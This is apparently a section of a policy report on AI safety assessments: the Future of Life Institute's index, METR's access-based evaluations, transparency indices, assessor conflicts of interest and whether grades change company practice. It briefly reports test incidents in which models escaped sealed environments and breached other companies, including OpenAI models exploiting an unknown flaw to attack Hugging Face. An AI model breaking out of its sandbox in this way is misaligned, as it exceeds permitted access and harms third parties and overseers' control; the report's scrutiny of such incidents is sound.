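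Neither company knew about the breaches when the Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Anthropic later found its cases by searching 141,006 test runs, and the two victims it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. Asking Anthropic about breaches before the June cutoff therefore wouldn't have uncovered them. An assessor could have learned more by asking how the company checks that its test environments are sealed, and how often it reads the records afterwards. Anthropic admits that it could have done both more thoroughly.

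From the end of July, Google knew about the breaches but readers didn't. If the Institute had stopped collecting evidence on 1 September, it would have found three incidents at Anthropic and none of the breaches at Google. A reviewer who assumed that unreported incidents hadn't happened would then have penalised Anthropic, which had published its failures.

The disclosures also showed that the Institute's grading sheet left out some work with outside testers. It listed Irregular as a tester for OpenAI and Meta but not for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, although both had used it. The omission may partly reflect how the Institute defined a tester, since Irregular supplied the environment for Anthropic's tests and may not have counted as an independent assessor of the model.

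### Do the incidents prove the ranking wrong?

Four companies have reported breaches linked to Irregular's tests: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. They are also the top four companies in the Institute's ranking, but this does not show that higher-ranked companies are less safe.

A company can have this kind of accident only if it runs this kind of test. Z.ai reported that it had commissioned no outside tests before release, so it avoided the accident but may know less about what its models can do. To report an incident, a company also has to look for it and be willing to publish it. The absence of reported breaches at DeepSeek or Mistral could mean better security, fewer tests, less checking or less openness.

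There are also too few incidents to compare developers reliably. Anthropic's three incidents involved six of its 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A developer that was just as careful but ran a tenth as many tests would expect 0.3 incidents and, if incidents were independent, would have about a 74% chance of having none, so its clean record would be almost no evidence that it was safer. Google hasn't given a comparable number of runs, so nobody outside the company can calculate its rate.

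The incidents weren't independent either. An Irregular spokesperson said the same problem had affected several AI companies, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). If one supplier's error caused most of the breaches, they are better evidence of the industry's dependence on that supplier than of differences between its customers. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face also differed in kind, because its models escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's used a connection that someone had left open.

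For the same reasons, the incidents can't confirm the ranking. Anthropic, which ranked first, searched its records and published the results within a week of finding them, while Google stayed silent for about seven weeks. This fits their grades for information sharing, a B+ for Anthropic and a B- for Google DeepMind, but it is a single comparison, and Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, so its July account was incomplete.

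To test a ranking properly, researchers would need data on many incidents, a common definition of an incident, and the number of tests or users behind each company's incident count. Companies would also have to report incidents whether or not anyone was hurt.

### Does the index penalise open-weight models?

Mistral, which came last in summer 2026, told Axios that the Institute's approach penalises open-source efforts such as its own. Its customers can download its models and add the safety controls they need. Mistral also argued that it is risky for a handful of companies to decide privately what is safe for everyone else. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told AFP (carried by NDTV) that the Institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey and got no response.

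Tegmark's reply explains why some evidence is missing but doesn't answer the objection. The Institute's indicators provide a better answer. Releasing a leading model's weights counts against a company under the fine-tuning indicator, because anyone can then remove the safeguards. But it helps the company's score on user privacy, because customers can run the model on their own computers without sending data to the developer.

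The direct penalty is also small. If reviewers weighted the nine indicators in the Current Harms domain equally, moving Mistral from an F to an A on fine-tuning would raise its overall score by about 0.07, from 0.33 to 0.40. That is still below the 0.47 of DeepSeek, which also releases its weights. Most of Mistral's failing grades have other causes. It has published no governance structure or safety framework, and releasing weights doesn't prevent a company from publishing a framework. The Institute also found that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the most serious risks.

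Mistral has a stronger case on the benchmarks, which test the model as Mistral supplies it, while a bank or hospital might add filters. An index could be fairer to Mistral by also testing typical deployments. But criminals can download the same model and won't add filters, so the results for the bare model are still relevant to misuse.

### Are Chinese companies judged fairly?

The Chinese rules that the Institute summarises for its reviewers may require companies to register their algorithms and assess the security of a service before launching it. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. If regulators hold assessments that a company hasn't published, the grading sheets can't include them.

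Chinese law requires companies to label AI-generated content, so the Institute recorded watermarks for text and images at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, while it found none for text at Anthropic. Whether the company or the government chose the label makes no difference to someone who wants to recognise AI-generated content, but it matters to someone judging how responsibly a company behaves when nobody forces it to. The Institute leans towards this second view, remarking that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect their regulatory environment and not independent leadership on safety.

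The context is a weaker explanation of the three companies' F grades for risk assessment. According to the Institute, no binding national rule in China explicitly covers the most extreme risks of advanced AI. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangers, but its detailed testing requirements concentrate on cyberattacks. A reviewer therefore can't assume that the law has made a Chinese company test for biological risk. The grading may have been unfair to Chinese companies on some indicators, but the evidence doesn't show that they meet the risk assessment standard without disclosing it.

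### A warning from Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford first published in October 2023, avoids one of these problems by scoring developers on how much they disclose, not on how safe they are. According to Wang and colleagues, who modelled their method on it, its 100 indicators cover the resources used to build a model (such as data and computing power), the model's properties, and its distribution and effects on society. Even so, the index attracted objections that also apply to safety indices.

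EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models, argued that the index really measured how well companies document a commercial product. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 48% although the company had disclosed almost nothing about how it built the model. BLOOM-Z, an open research model, lost points for not reporting things like how many people its use affected, which developers can't know when anyone can download their model. EleutherAI counted more than ten questions that didn't apply to BLOOM-Z and calculated a corrected score of 85%. The critics had an interest in the result, since they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had.

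The Stanford researchers replied to some of these points in correspondence that EleutherAI quotes. They said they would give a developer points for stating that it doesn't store or sell user data. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to expect a research project to deny everything someone might later ask about. The researchers also said that releasing a model's weights helps a developer on six indicators. EleutherAI answered that GPT-4 had earned five of the six although its weights are not public. It conceded that open models had still scored higher than closed ones overall, despite the bias it alleged.

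Two of the Stanford researchers, Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, later worked with Wang on the White House study, where the team did the opposite and gave full marks on watermarking to companies that made no audio or image models. Neither approach is ideal, since a zero penalizes a developer for something that doesn't apply to it and full marks reward it for doing nothing. Assessors could instead leave such questions out of the developer's total. If the assessor decides which questions apply, a company can't avoid an awkward one by refusing to answer, as it could if all unanswered questions were left out.

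EleutherAI objected more generally that companies can earn points by hiring people to write documents. It compared this to a gun maker handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries, which may be good practice but doesn't make the company more transparent or its guns safer. The Stanford researchers had themselves written that "transparency does not equate to responsibility." The objection is more serious for a safety index, because readers expect its grade to describe how a company behaves.

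## How independent are the assessors?

The Future of Life Institute and METR take no payment from the companies they assess, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. But METR needs those companies' cooperation for most of its work, and the Institute campaigns for restrictions on the companies it grades.

An assessor can depend on others for money or for access to evidence. It can also have a policy goal that some results would support, or personal ties to the people and documents it assesses. These influences can bias its findings in different directions.

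| Dependence | How it could bias an assessment | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| Money from a company | The assessor wants the company to hire it again | Too kind to that company |
| Money from donors | Donors worried about AI may prefer assessors who find danger; donors with shares may favour one company | Too harsh on the industry, or too kind to one company |
| Access | The assessor avoids conclusions that could end the cooperation | Too kind to companies that cooperate |
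| Policy goal | The assessor picks indicators or standards that support its campaign | Too harsh on the industry, kinder to companies that agree with it |
| Personal ties | The assessor judges friends, opponents, former colleagues or its own past advice | Either |

### Who pays the assessors?

Current donors have little financial leverage over the Future of Life Institute. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made an unconditional donation that the Institute uses partly as an endowment. The June 2026 version of the Institute's *Finances* reports only $85,000 in income from individual and new donors in 2024, against spending of about $17 million, so losing all of those donors would barely affect its budget.

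InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* puts Buterin's gift at $665.8 million. *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, a news post by the cryptocurrency exchange BingX, reports that the Institute sold the donated tokens for around $500 million. It also reports that Buterin no longer feels closely aligned with the Institute because it has moved from a broad agenda on existential risks to political advocacy about AI. Ergin's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Concerns Over FLI's Shift In Strategy* reports that Buterin would prefer to reduce global risks with open-source defensive technology. The crypto press is not the strongest source, but these accounts fit the Institute's statement that its largest donor has no role in its decisions.

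Some of the Future of Life Institute's other funders have links to companies in the index. Elon Musk paid for its first grant programme soon after its founding in 2014, and the index now grades his company xAI. Any goodwill from his early support did not prevent xAI from receiving an F in summer 2026. According to the current version of its *Finances*, the Institute accepts no donations from large technology companies, AI companies or governments, and it names xAI and Anthropic among those it refuses.

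Jaan Tallinn has ties to both the Institute and Anthropic, one of the companies it grades. He has donated to the Institute and sits on its five-member board, and in June 2026 the Institute described him as the one donor who influences its positions. Anthropic announced in 2021 that he had led its first large funding round. If he still has a stake, he would gain from Anthropic looking safer than its competitors, and Anthropic has come first in every edition. However, an outside panel sets the grades, and SaferAI and AI Lab Watch also put Anthropic first in 2025. The board has a conflict-of-interest policy, but the Institute doesn't mention Tallinn's investment on its finance page. The Institute should disclose the investment alongside the grades.

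METR also relies on donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it can't accept donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. The rule used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, wrote that METR was open to such donations if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. Employees often own shares in their company, so the stricter rule removed a conflict of interest.

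Some indirect links remain. METR assesses Google and receives funding from Schmidt Sciences, which Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt co-founded. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended about $1.5 million for the organisation from which METR grew. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. METR doesn't name Coefficient Giving among its current supporters.

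The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) accepts money from some sources that METR refuses. Its donors include current and former employees of leading AI companies, though not executives. It had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). Miles Brundage, who was lead author on the paper that proposed the AI Assurance Levels, founded AVERI after seven years at OpenAI. He told Kahn that the donors from AI companies "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. AVERI doesn't audit companies itself, but it wants to shape the standards auditors will use.

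That may well be true, but an employee with valuable shares also has a reason to prefer audits that the company can pass, which could push AVERI towards gentler audits. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI risks and writes standards for AI. It could profit if audits became common, so its support could lead AVERI to favour more of them.

Apollo Research, which assesses models for OpenAI, disagrees with METR about payment. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation, following the model of larger, well-established industries. Financial auditors, for example, charge the firms they audit. Fees would let evaluators grow without relying on a few philanthropists, but an evaluator with one or two large clients can't easily afford to lose one.

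A few funders support several assessors. According to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*, the Institute had received $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by 2022. METR also receives money on that fund's recommendation, Coefficient Giving supports AVERI, and the investor Geoff Ralston supports both AVERI and METR. This overlap doesn't obviously favour any company. But if several assessors conclude that the industry is doing badly, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people with similar worries chose which assessors to fund.

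### What does METR owe for its access?

METR depends on companies more for access than for money. It lists 22 risk assessments up to September 2026, and labels 19 as done in partnership with a company and three as done without any company involvement. Those three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, which anyone could download. METR would find it much harder to assess OpenAI or Anthropic without their help.

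The companies also supply free tokens, which METR uses for research and engineering as well as for assessments. METR calls the amount significant but doesn't give its value. Barnes lists the free access among METR's conflicting incentives and says several companies provide it even when METR isn't evaluating their models. A company that disliked a report could therefore harm METR's other research by cutting off the tokens. The likely bias is towards gentler wording about companies that cooperate, and METR has conceded that its relationships affected what it published in the Frontier Risk Report.

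Readers can't see all of these relationships. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six confidentiality levels and covers METR's funding and relationships with AI companies as well as technical secrets. METR needs such a policy to receive unpublished material, but the public lists may not show everything a reader would want to know about its ties to a company.

The Future of Life Institute depends much less on access to companies, because it can grade them from public documents. It gave Mistral a failing grade although the company answered none of its survey questions. Its remaining reliance on companies' answers could make it harsher, since answering the survey counts towards the grade.

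### Can the Institute campaign and grade fairly?

One of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement. The Future of Life Institute organised that statement itself, as Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported when the statement launched. The Institute confirms this in its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), and it also asked its newsletter readers to sign. But in the grading sheet, the Institute describes the statement only as an open letter backed by a broad coalition and doesn't name the organiser.

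The Institute launched the statement on 22 October 2025 and used it as an indicator in the winter edition, for which it stopped collecting evidence on 8 November. Companies therefore had 17 days to endorse it, and their response could affect their grades.

By summer 2026, Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, was the only company leader on the Institute's list of signatories. Six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had also signed. Alibaba Cloud finished just behind Z.ai. Its leader had not signed, and it had not answered the survey. Two indicators about the Institute's own projects may therefore have determined which company came fifth.

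One argument for including the statement is that a company that accepts a public limit on its own products gives some evidence of how it would weigh safety against profit. But a careful company that opposes a ban would lose marks for disagreeing with the Institute about policy. Two other indicators in the information sharing domain raise a milder version of this problem. They cover how openly company leaders discuss catastrophic risks and how the company engages with AI safety laws. The Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for such laws in February 2026.

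Campaigning has become a large part of the Institute's work. The Institute spent $5.8 million on media and outreach in 2025, according to its accounts, more than it spent on staff and roughly three times its media budget for 2024.

An organisation that wants regulation benefits if unregulated companies look careless, and the publicity for the statement shows how a campaign can stretch the evidence. In Hardin's press release, the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He apparently got this figure from a poll in which only 5% supported the current unregulated development of AI. In the same poll, a much smaller but still clear majority of 64% wanted developers to wait for scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe and controllable.

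One way to check whether the Institute's policy goal distorted the ranking is to leave out the two domains closest to its campaigns, information sharing and existential safety. Judging by the published letter grades, the top four companies would keep their order, Alibaba Cloud would overtake Z.ai, and Anthropic's average would rise only from 2.55 to 2.68. The choice of indicators therefore probably made little difference to the ranking, though this test can't show whether reviewers were too strict in every domain.

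### Who sits on the panel?

Six of the seven reviewers in summer 2026 work at universities: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sharon Li, Yi Zeng and Robert Trager. The seventh, Sneha Revanur, is the founder and president of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation.

Some of the academics have taken public positions too. Krueger founded an organisation called Evitable, and his biography in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) lists advocacy among his methods for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. He also initiated a statement on that risk, which the Center for AI Safety published. The Institute tells reviewers which company leaders signed it. Russell signed the Superintelligence Statement, and Hardin quotes him defending it. Trager regularly advises industry leaders, a tie that could work in companies' favour.

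The Institute says it chose the reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". Its methodology doesn't define a conflict, and it doesn't publish declarations by individual reviewers. It presumably means ties to the companies, because otherwise Russell would have a conflict on the indicator about the statement, which he signed.

In its survey, the Institute asks companies whether their outside testers have financial ties, governance ties or a material commercial dependence on them. It gives less detail about the independence of its own reviewers. It could ask them similar questions and publish the answers, including whether their organisations receive grants from the Institute, which gave $26.7 million to charitable organisations in 2025.

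People who have studied catastrophic risks from AI for years tend to have views on what governments should do about them, so the Institute could not assemble a panel with no opinions, and such a panel would probably not be worth having. The Institute could instead balance the panel by adding an expert who opposes its policies, such as someone who thinks releasing model weights makes AI safer.

SaferAI and METR have ties to the documents they assess. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, and G42 placed third in SaferAI's ratings. That needn't reflect favouritism, because a company advised by the people who set the criteria will tend to meet more of them.

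METR has advised developers on their frameworks, and many companies have adopted policies based on an approach it prototyped. METR might therefore find it awkward to conclude that the approach doesn't work. People also move between the few organisations in this field. Ryan Greenblatt took part in the Hugging Face investigation for Redwood Research, and METR now lists him among its staff.

### Is published evidence a good enough defence?

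The Institute can answer the charge of bias well because it publishes the evidence, outsiders set the grades, and reviewers can give written reasons. An assessor's goals also don't make its findings false. Anyone can check, for example, that Mistral has no published safety framework, and this is true whether or not the Institute wants new laws.

This defence works for facts but less well for grades, because the Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. Suppose five reviewers grade every domain, and two of them have policy commitments that lead them to mark Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a full letter too low. Each company's overall score would then be 0.4 too low. The three would keep their order, but Anthropic's 2.66 should have been 3.06, a B, and the Institute's finding that no company scored above a C+ would be wrong. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers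 cannot rule it out.

Readers can't fully judge the reviewers' independence from their written reasons, because the Institute quotes reviewers without naming them. A comment such as "entirely inadequate" explains why a grade is low but not why it is a D+ rather than a C-.

The Institute could publish two averages for each domain, one for all reviewers and one that excludes those who lead campaigning groups or signed its statement. If the averages were close, the objection would be much weaker. There are so few reviewers that publishing both averages might reveal the grade one of them gave, so the Institute would need the reviewers' consent.

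Few people seem to have publicly criticised the index's independence in detail. Mistral complained to Axios about the treatment of open models, but it was disputing what counts as safe, not the Institute's motives. Buterin criticised the Institute's political strategy in general rather than the index. The lack of such criticism is only weak evidence that the index is fair, because companies with good grades have little reason to object and companies with bad grades may not want to draw attention to them.

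### Which safeguards do assessors use?

Assessors already use several safeguards, but unevenly. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, sets a useful example in disclosing donations. Its *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more with their dates and amounts, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Publishing the amount shows readers how much Epoch AI depends on that funder, though it doesn't reduce the dependence. METR names many of its supporters without saying how much each gave.

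| Safeguard | Examples | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Funding separate from the companies assessed | The Institute and METR refuse AI companies' money | Donors' investments; free tokens |
| Conflict declarations | METR promises to disclose unresolved conflicts in its assessments; SaferAI disclosed its work for G42 | The Institute's reviewers have no published individual declarations |
| Labels for company involvement | METR marks each assessment as a partnership or as independent of the company | How much the company influenced the result |
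| Fact-checking by companies | METR sent companies a draft of the Frontier Risk Report | Which sentences changed afterwards |
| A record of corrections | METR published separate reviews of two versions of an Anthropic report; the Institute corrected an error on its website | Corrections are hard to find without a single dated log |
| A second team | Two of Wang and colleagues' researchers scored every item independently | Both may share the same assumptions |

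Fact-checking works best when the company can correct errors but can't negotiate the conclusion. An assessor could publish the company's comments alongside the assessor's replies, leaving out only confidential details, so that readers could tell whether a change corrected an error or softened a criticism.

The most direct test of the Institute's index would be for a second team to grade the same evidence. The grading sheets are public, so a university or a critic of the Institute could recruit its own panel, including people who oppose a ban on superintelligence. If that panel also gave the best company a C+, readers would have much less reason to attribute the low grades to the Institute's politics.

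## Do assessments change what companies do?

Assessments have led companies to answer questions and publish more about themselves, at least for a while. There is much less evidence that public grades have made companies act more safely. By summer 2026, the four companies with the highest grades in the AI Safety Index had all weakened an important safety promise.

The people who run these assessments hope that published comparisons will make companies worry about their reputations and disclose more to improve their positions. Once outsiders can see a company's practices, it has a reason to improve those too. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) expect to influence companies directly, by discussing disclosures with them, and indirectly, through the policymakers, journalists, customers and investors who use the scores. *AI Company Safety Practices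 Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), published when the Future of Life Institute released its winter 2025 index, presents the index's recommendations as ways for companies to improve both their practices and their scores.

An assessment may not change what a company does. The company might ignore its grade, publish more without changing anything else, or improve for unrelated reasons.

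### Do companies care about their scores?

Companies seem to care enough about their scores to spend staff time on them. *AI's big players all flunked a major transparency assessment of their LLMs* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that before Stanford published its first Transparency Index in 2023, all ten companies corresponded with the researchers about their draft scores, and eight contested specific ones. They argued for an average of 8.75 more points and got 1.25.

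But companies may care mostly about not looking bad. In the 2025 edition, the five companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle of the ranking (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If so, a ranking can discourage companies from falling far behind but won't do much to push them towards the top.

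Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute claims a larger effect. He told Axios in July 2026 that the Institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and pointed out that more than half of the companies now took part. He may know this from people inside the companies, but the Axios article contains no example of a changed practice or confirmation from a company. Answering the survey shows that a company cares what the Institute writes about it, which is only the first stage in changing what the company does.

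### Why did two companies publish their whistleblowing policies?

Of the nine companies in the summer 2026 index, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute. The index can't have caused OpenAI to publish its policy, and it's uncertain whether the index influenced Anthropic's decision to do so.

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, two months before the Institute's first index. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* connects the decision to publish to a row that July over the company's non-disclosure agreements, which seemed to require staff to seek permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop such reports. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) already covered breaches of company rules on the safe development and testing of AI, as well as more usual subjects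 such as fraud and harassment. When OpenAI (2026) introduced a revised version, it gave the value of debate about AI safety as the reason for the policy and didn't mention any outside assessment.

The timing at Anthropic fits the assessors' account better. For its winter 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies with unpublished whistleblowing policies why they kept them private. The Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records Anthropic's reply that it expected to share more publicly in the near future. Anthropic published a policy that December. The question may have helped, but Anthropic could have decided to publish before it received the survey.

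Others were also calling for published policies. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, had launched a campaign for them in July 2025, with more than 35 signatories. In a press release about the campaign, Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), a German whistleblower support group, cited the Institute's index as echoing its call for safe ways to raise concerns. The index may therefore have helped the campaign, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much either influenced the company.

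AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That may be too generous, because less than three months earlier California had passed SB 53, which strengthens protections for AI whistleblowers. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic links its whistleblowing channels to a G7 code of conduct and an industry alliance, but not to an assessment.

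Pressure can also make a company hostile. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company had sent his organisation a cease-and-desist letter about the campaign. He didn't name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

### Transparency scores rose, then fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers the clearest evidence that an assessment can increase disclosure. It also shows that scores are hard to compare over time.

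| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Indicators | How researchers got the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Original 100 | Collected public information; companies could object |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Same 100 | Companies submitted reports and could add new information |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Revised 100 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers compiled evidence on six |

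In 2024 companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company assessed in both years disclosed something new. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models. The companies published the new information in reports written for the index, so it is reasonable to credit the index with much of the increase. However, the average covers only the fourteen companies that agreed to submit a report.

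The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several existing ones stricter, and assessed companies that had not written a report. The published figures imply that the seven companies that wrote one averaged about 54, close to the 2024 average, while the other six averaged about 25. Much of the fall may therefore come from the change in who took part.

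Part of the drop in scores probably reflects less disclosure. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14 although both submitted reports, and harder indicators may not explain all of that. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although all three were still in the index. Assessors therefore have to keep checking whether companies still disclose what they did before.

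Five of the largest companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) appeared in all three editions. Their average score was about 38 in 2023 and, judging by the published figures, about 38 again in 2025. Because the test had become harder, a similar score could mean some progress, but it falls short of the steady improvement the assessors hoped for.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, found uneven progress between 2025 and 2026 in how organisations report the effects of their models after release. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* reviewed more than 150 documents covering 13 organisations. The leading organisations made significant progress in sharing how people use their models, and moderate progress in supporting research into effects on society, reporting incidents and sharing user feedback.

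The rest of the field made only limited progress on reporting incidents. Its progress on usage information is unclear because the summary describes it as "limited" in one place and "moderate" in another. The public still can't find out how common serious incidents and most kinds of misuse are. The findings describe what changed but not why, so they can't show whether assessments caused the changes.

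### The promise to pause

A promise to stop development if a model becomes too dangerous is among the most demanding commitments in a safety framework. Assessors read these frameworks closely, so if public comparison made companies keep their commitments, this one should have been hard to abandon.

In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own. Anthropic's new position depends partly on its competitors, a subject covered in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. One reviewer noted that OpenAI had also left room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option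 of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together under verifiable terms.

The reviewers criticised this retreat harshly, but the grades hardly show it. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Anthropic's and Meta's grades for their safety frameworks rose, and Google DeepMind's fell only slightly. The companies had made their frameworks more detailed in other respects, so the higher grades may be defensible. Still, an executive who looked only at the grade would see little penalty for weakening the promise.

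Companies also haven't fixed some other weaknesses despite repeated criticism, such as the shortage of numerical danger thresholds, which the Institute identified in earlier editions. They might have retreated further without assessments, but nobody can observe what they would have done.

At least one publicly traceable change came from a private review, when Anthropic corrected its 2025 sabotage report after questions from METR. Those questions led to the discovery of a specific mistake, whereas a letter grade leaves the company to decide what, if anything, to change. But this, too, was a correction to a report, and it doesn't show that Anthropic changed how it trains its models.

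### What happened when agencies rated polluters?

Environmental ratings are easier to study because they cover hundreds of firms and researchers can measure pollution directly. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, examined ratings by the agency KLD, which helped investors choose socially responsible companies. KLD had expanded its coverage, so many firms received their first rating without asking for one. This let the researchers compare changes in environmental performance at poorly rated firms with changes at other firms.

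Chatterji and Toffel found that firms with poor ratings later improved more than other firms, as they had predicted. They had also expected the strongest response from poorly rated firms that could improve at low cost or had the most to gain. Their study suggests that embarrassment can lead firms to behave better, not only to disclose more.

The study is limited because KLD didn't assign poor ratings at random. Firms with poor ratings had more room to improve, and some might have cut pollution anyway. The result also may not apply to AI. A factory can measure its toxic emissions in pounds, but nobody has a comparable measure of the risk an AI company creates. An AI company may find it easiest to improve its grade by writing a better policy.

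A later study by Sharkey and Bromley, described in Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters*, tracked toxic emissions at firms that KLD began rating between 2001 and 2004 and at firms that remained unrated. Being rated affected emissions regardless of the rating a firm received. If AI companies respond the same way, adding a company to an index could matter more than whether it gets a D or a C.

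Good ratings can have unwelcome effects too. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) warns of "likely unintended" effects and cites a thesis by B. W. Lewis on how positive recognition led firms to give less to charity. A company that comes first in every edition of a safety index might likewise decide that it has done enough on safety.

### Is the law a better explanation?

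New laws explain some recent disclosures at least as well as assessments do. The laws took shape during the same period and cover many of the same practices.

| Law or code | Main requirement | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | A voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | Duties apply since August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 |
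| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Audits from 2028 |

In December 2025 Anthropic published a second framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says this document is its compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations, so the company cites the law as a reason for it. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

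Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU Code scored slightly higher for transparency than those that hadn't. This is weaker evidence, because companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

One way to separate the law's influence from that of the grades is to look at what the law leaves to companies. SB 53, for example, lets a company decide much of what to promise in its framework. Companies have published more detailed frameworks while weakening their promises to pause, roughly as one would expect if the law had more influence than the grades. Stronger competition could also explain the weaker promises.

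The law may even encourage companies to promise less if California can fine them for breaking their own frameworks. There is no direct evidence that this led to the weaker pledges, but assessors should watch for it when they compare future versions of the frameworks.

Assessments can also influence companies through the law. According to Wan and colleagues, policymakers drew on the 2023 Transparency Index when they wrote the AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models. This is the index team's own account, but it suggests that an assessment could affect companies even if they ignored their scores. Illinois's audits could eventually check practices that outsiders can't see, although how much the public benefits will depend on how much of the findings people can read. Partnership on AI warns that recent legislation increasingly focuses on disclosures that aren't made public.

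### Improving the score instead of the practice

Companies can raise some scores without becoming any safer. In the 2024 Transparency Index, several companies newly disclosed that they had not used human labour to create training data. This was useful information, but providing it didn't require them to change how they treated anyone. Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that companies that wrote their own reports and worked more with the researchers scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort companies put into taking part.

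A safety index can give a company credit for publishing a whistleblowing policy that covers only some kinds of misconduct. The policy Anthropic published in December 2025 covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI, other misconduct, including other violations of the law, fell under policies that Anthropic had not published. The Institute still counts Anthropic among the two companies that have published a whistleblowing policy, though it grades the quality of policies separately, which should limit the credit for a partial one. Nothing suggests that Anthropic narrowed the document to improve its grade, but another company could publish a narrow policy for that reason.

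A published policy also doesn't show that employees can use it safely. The Institute's reviewers found OpenAI's whistleblowing record inconsistent with its policy, although OpenAI was the first major AI company to publish one. AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous and how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation. Companies could manipulate these figures too, for example by discouraging reports, but it would be harder to improve the figures just by rewriting a document.
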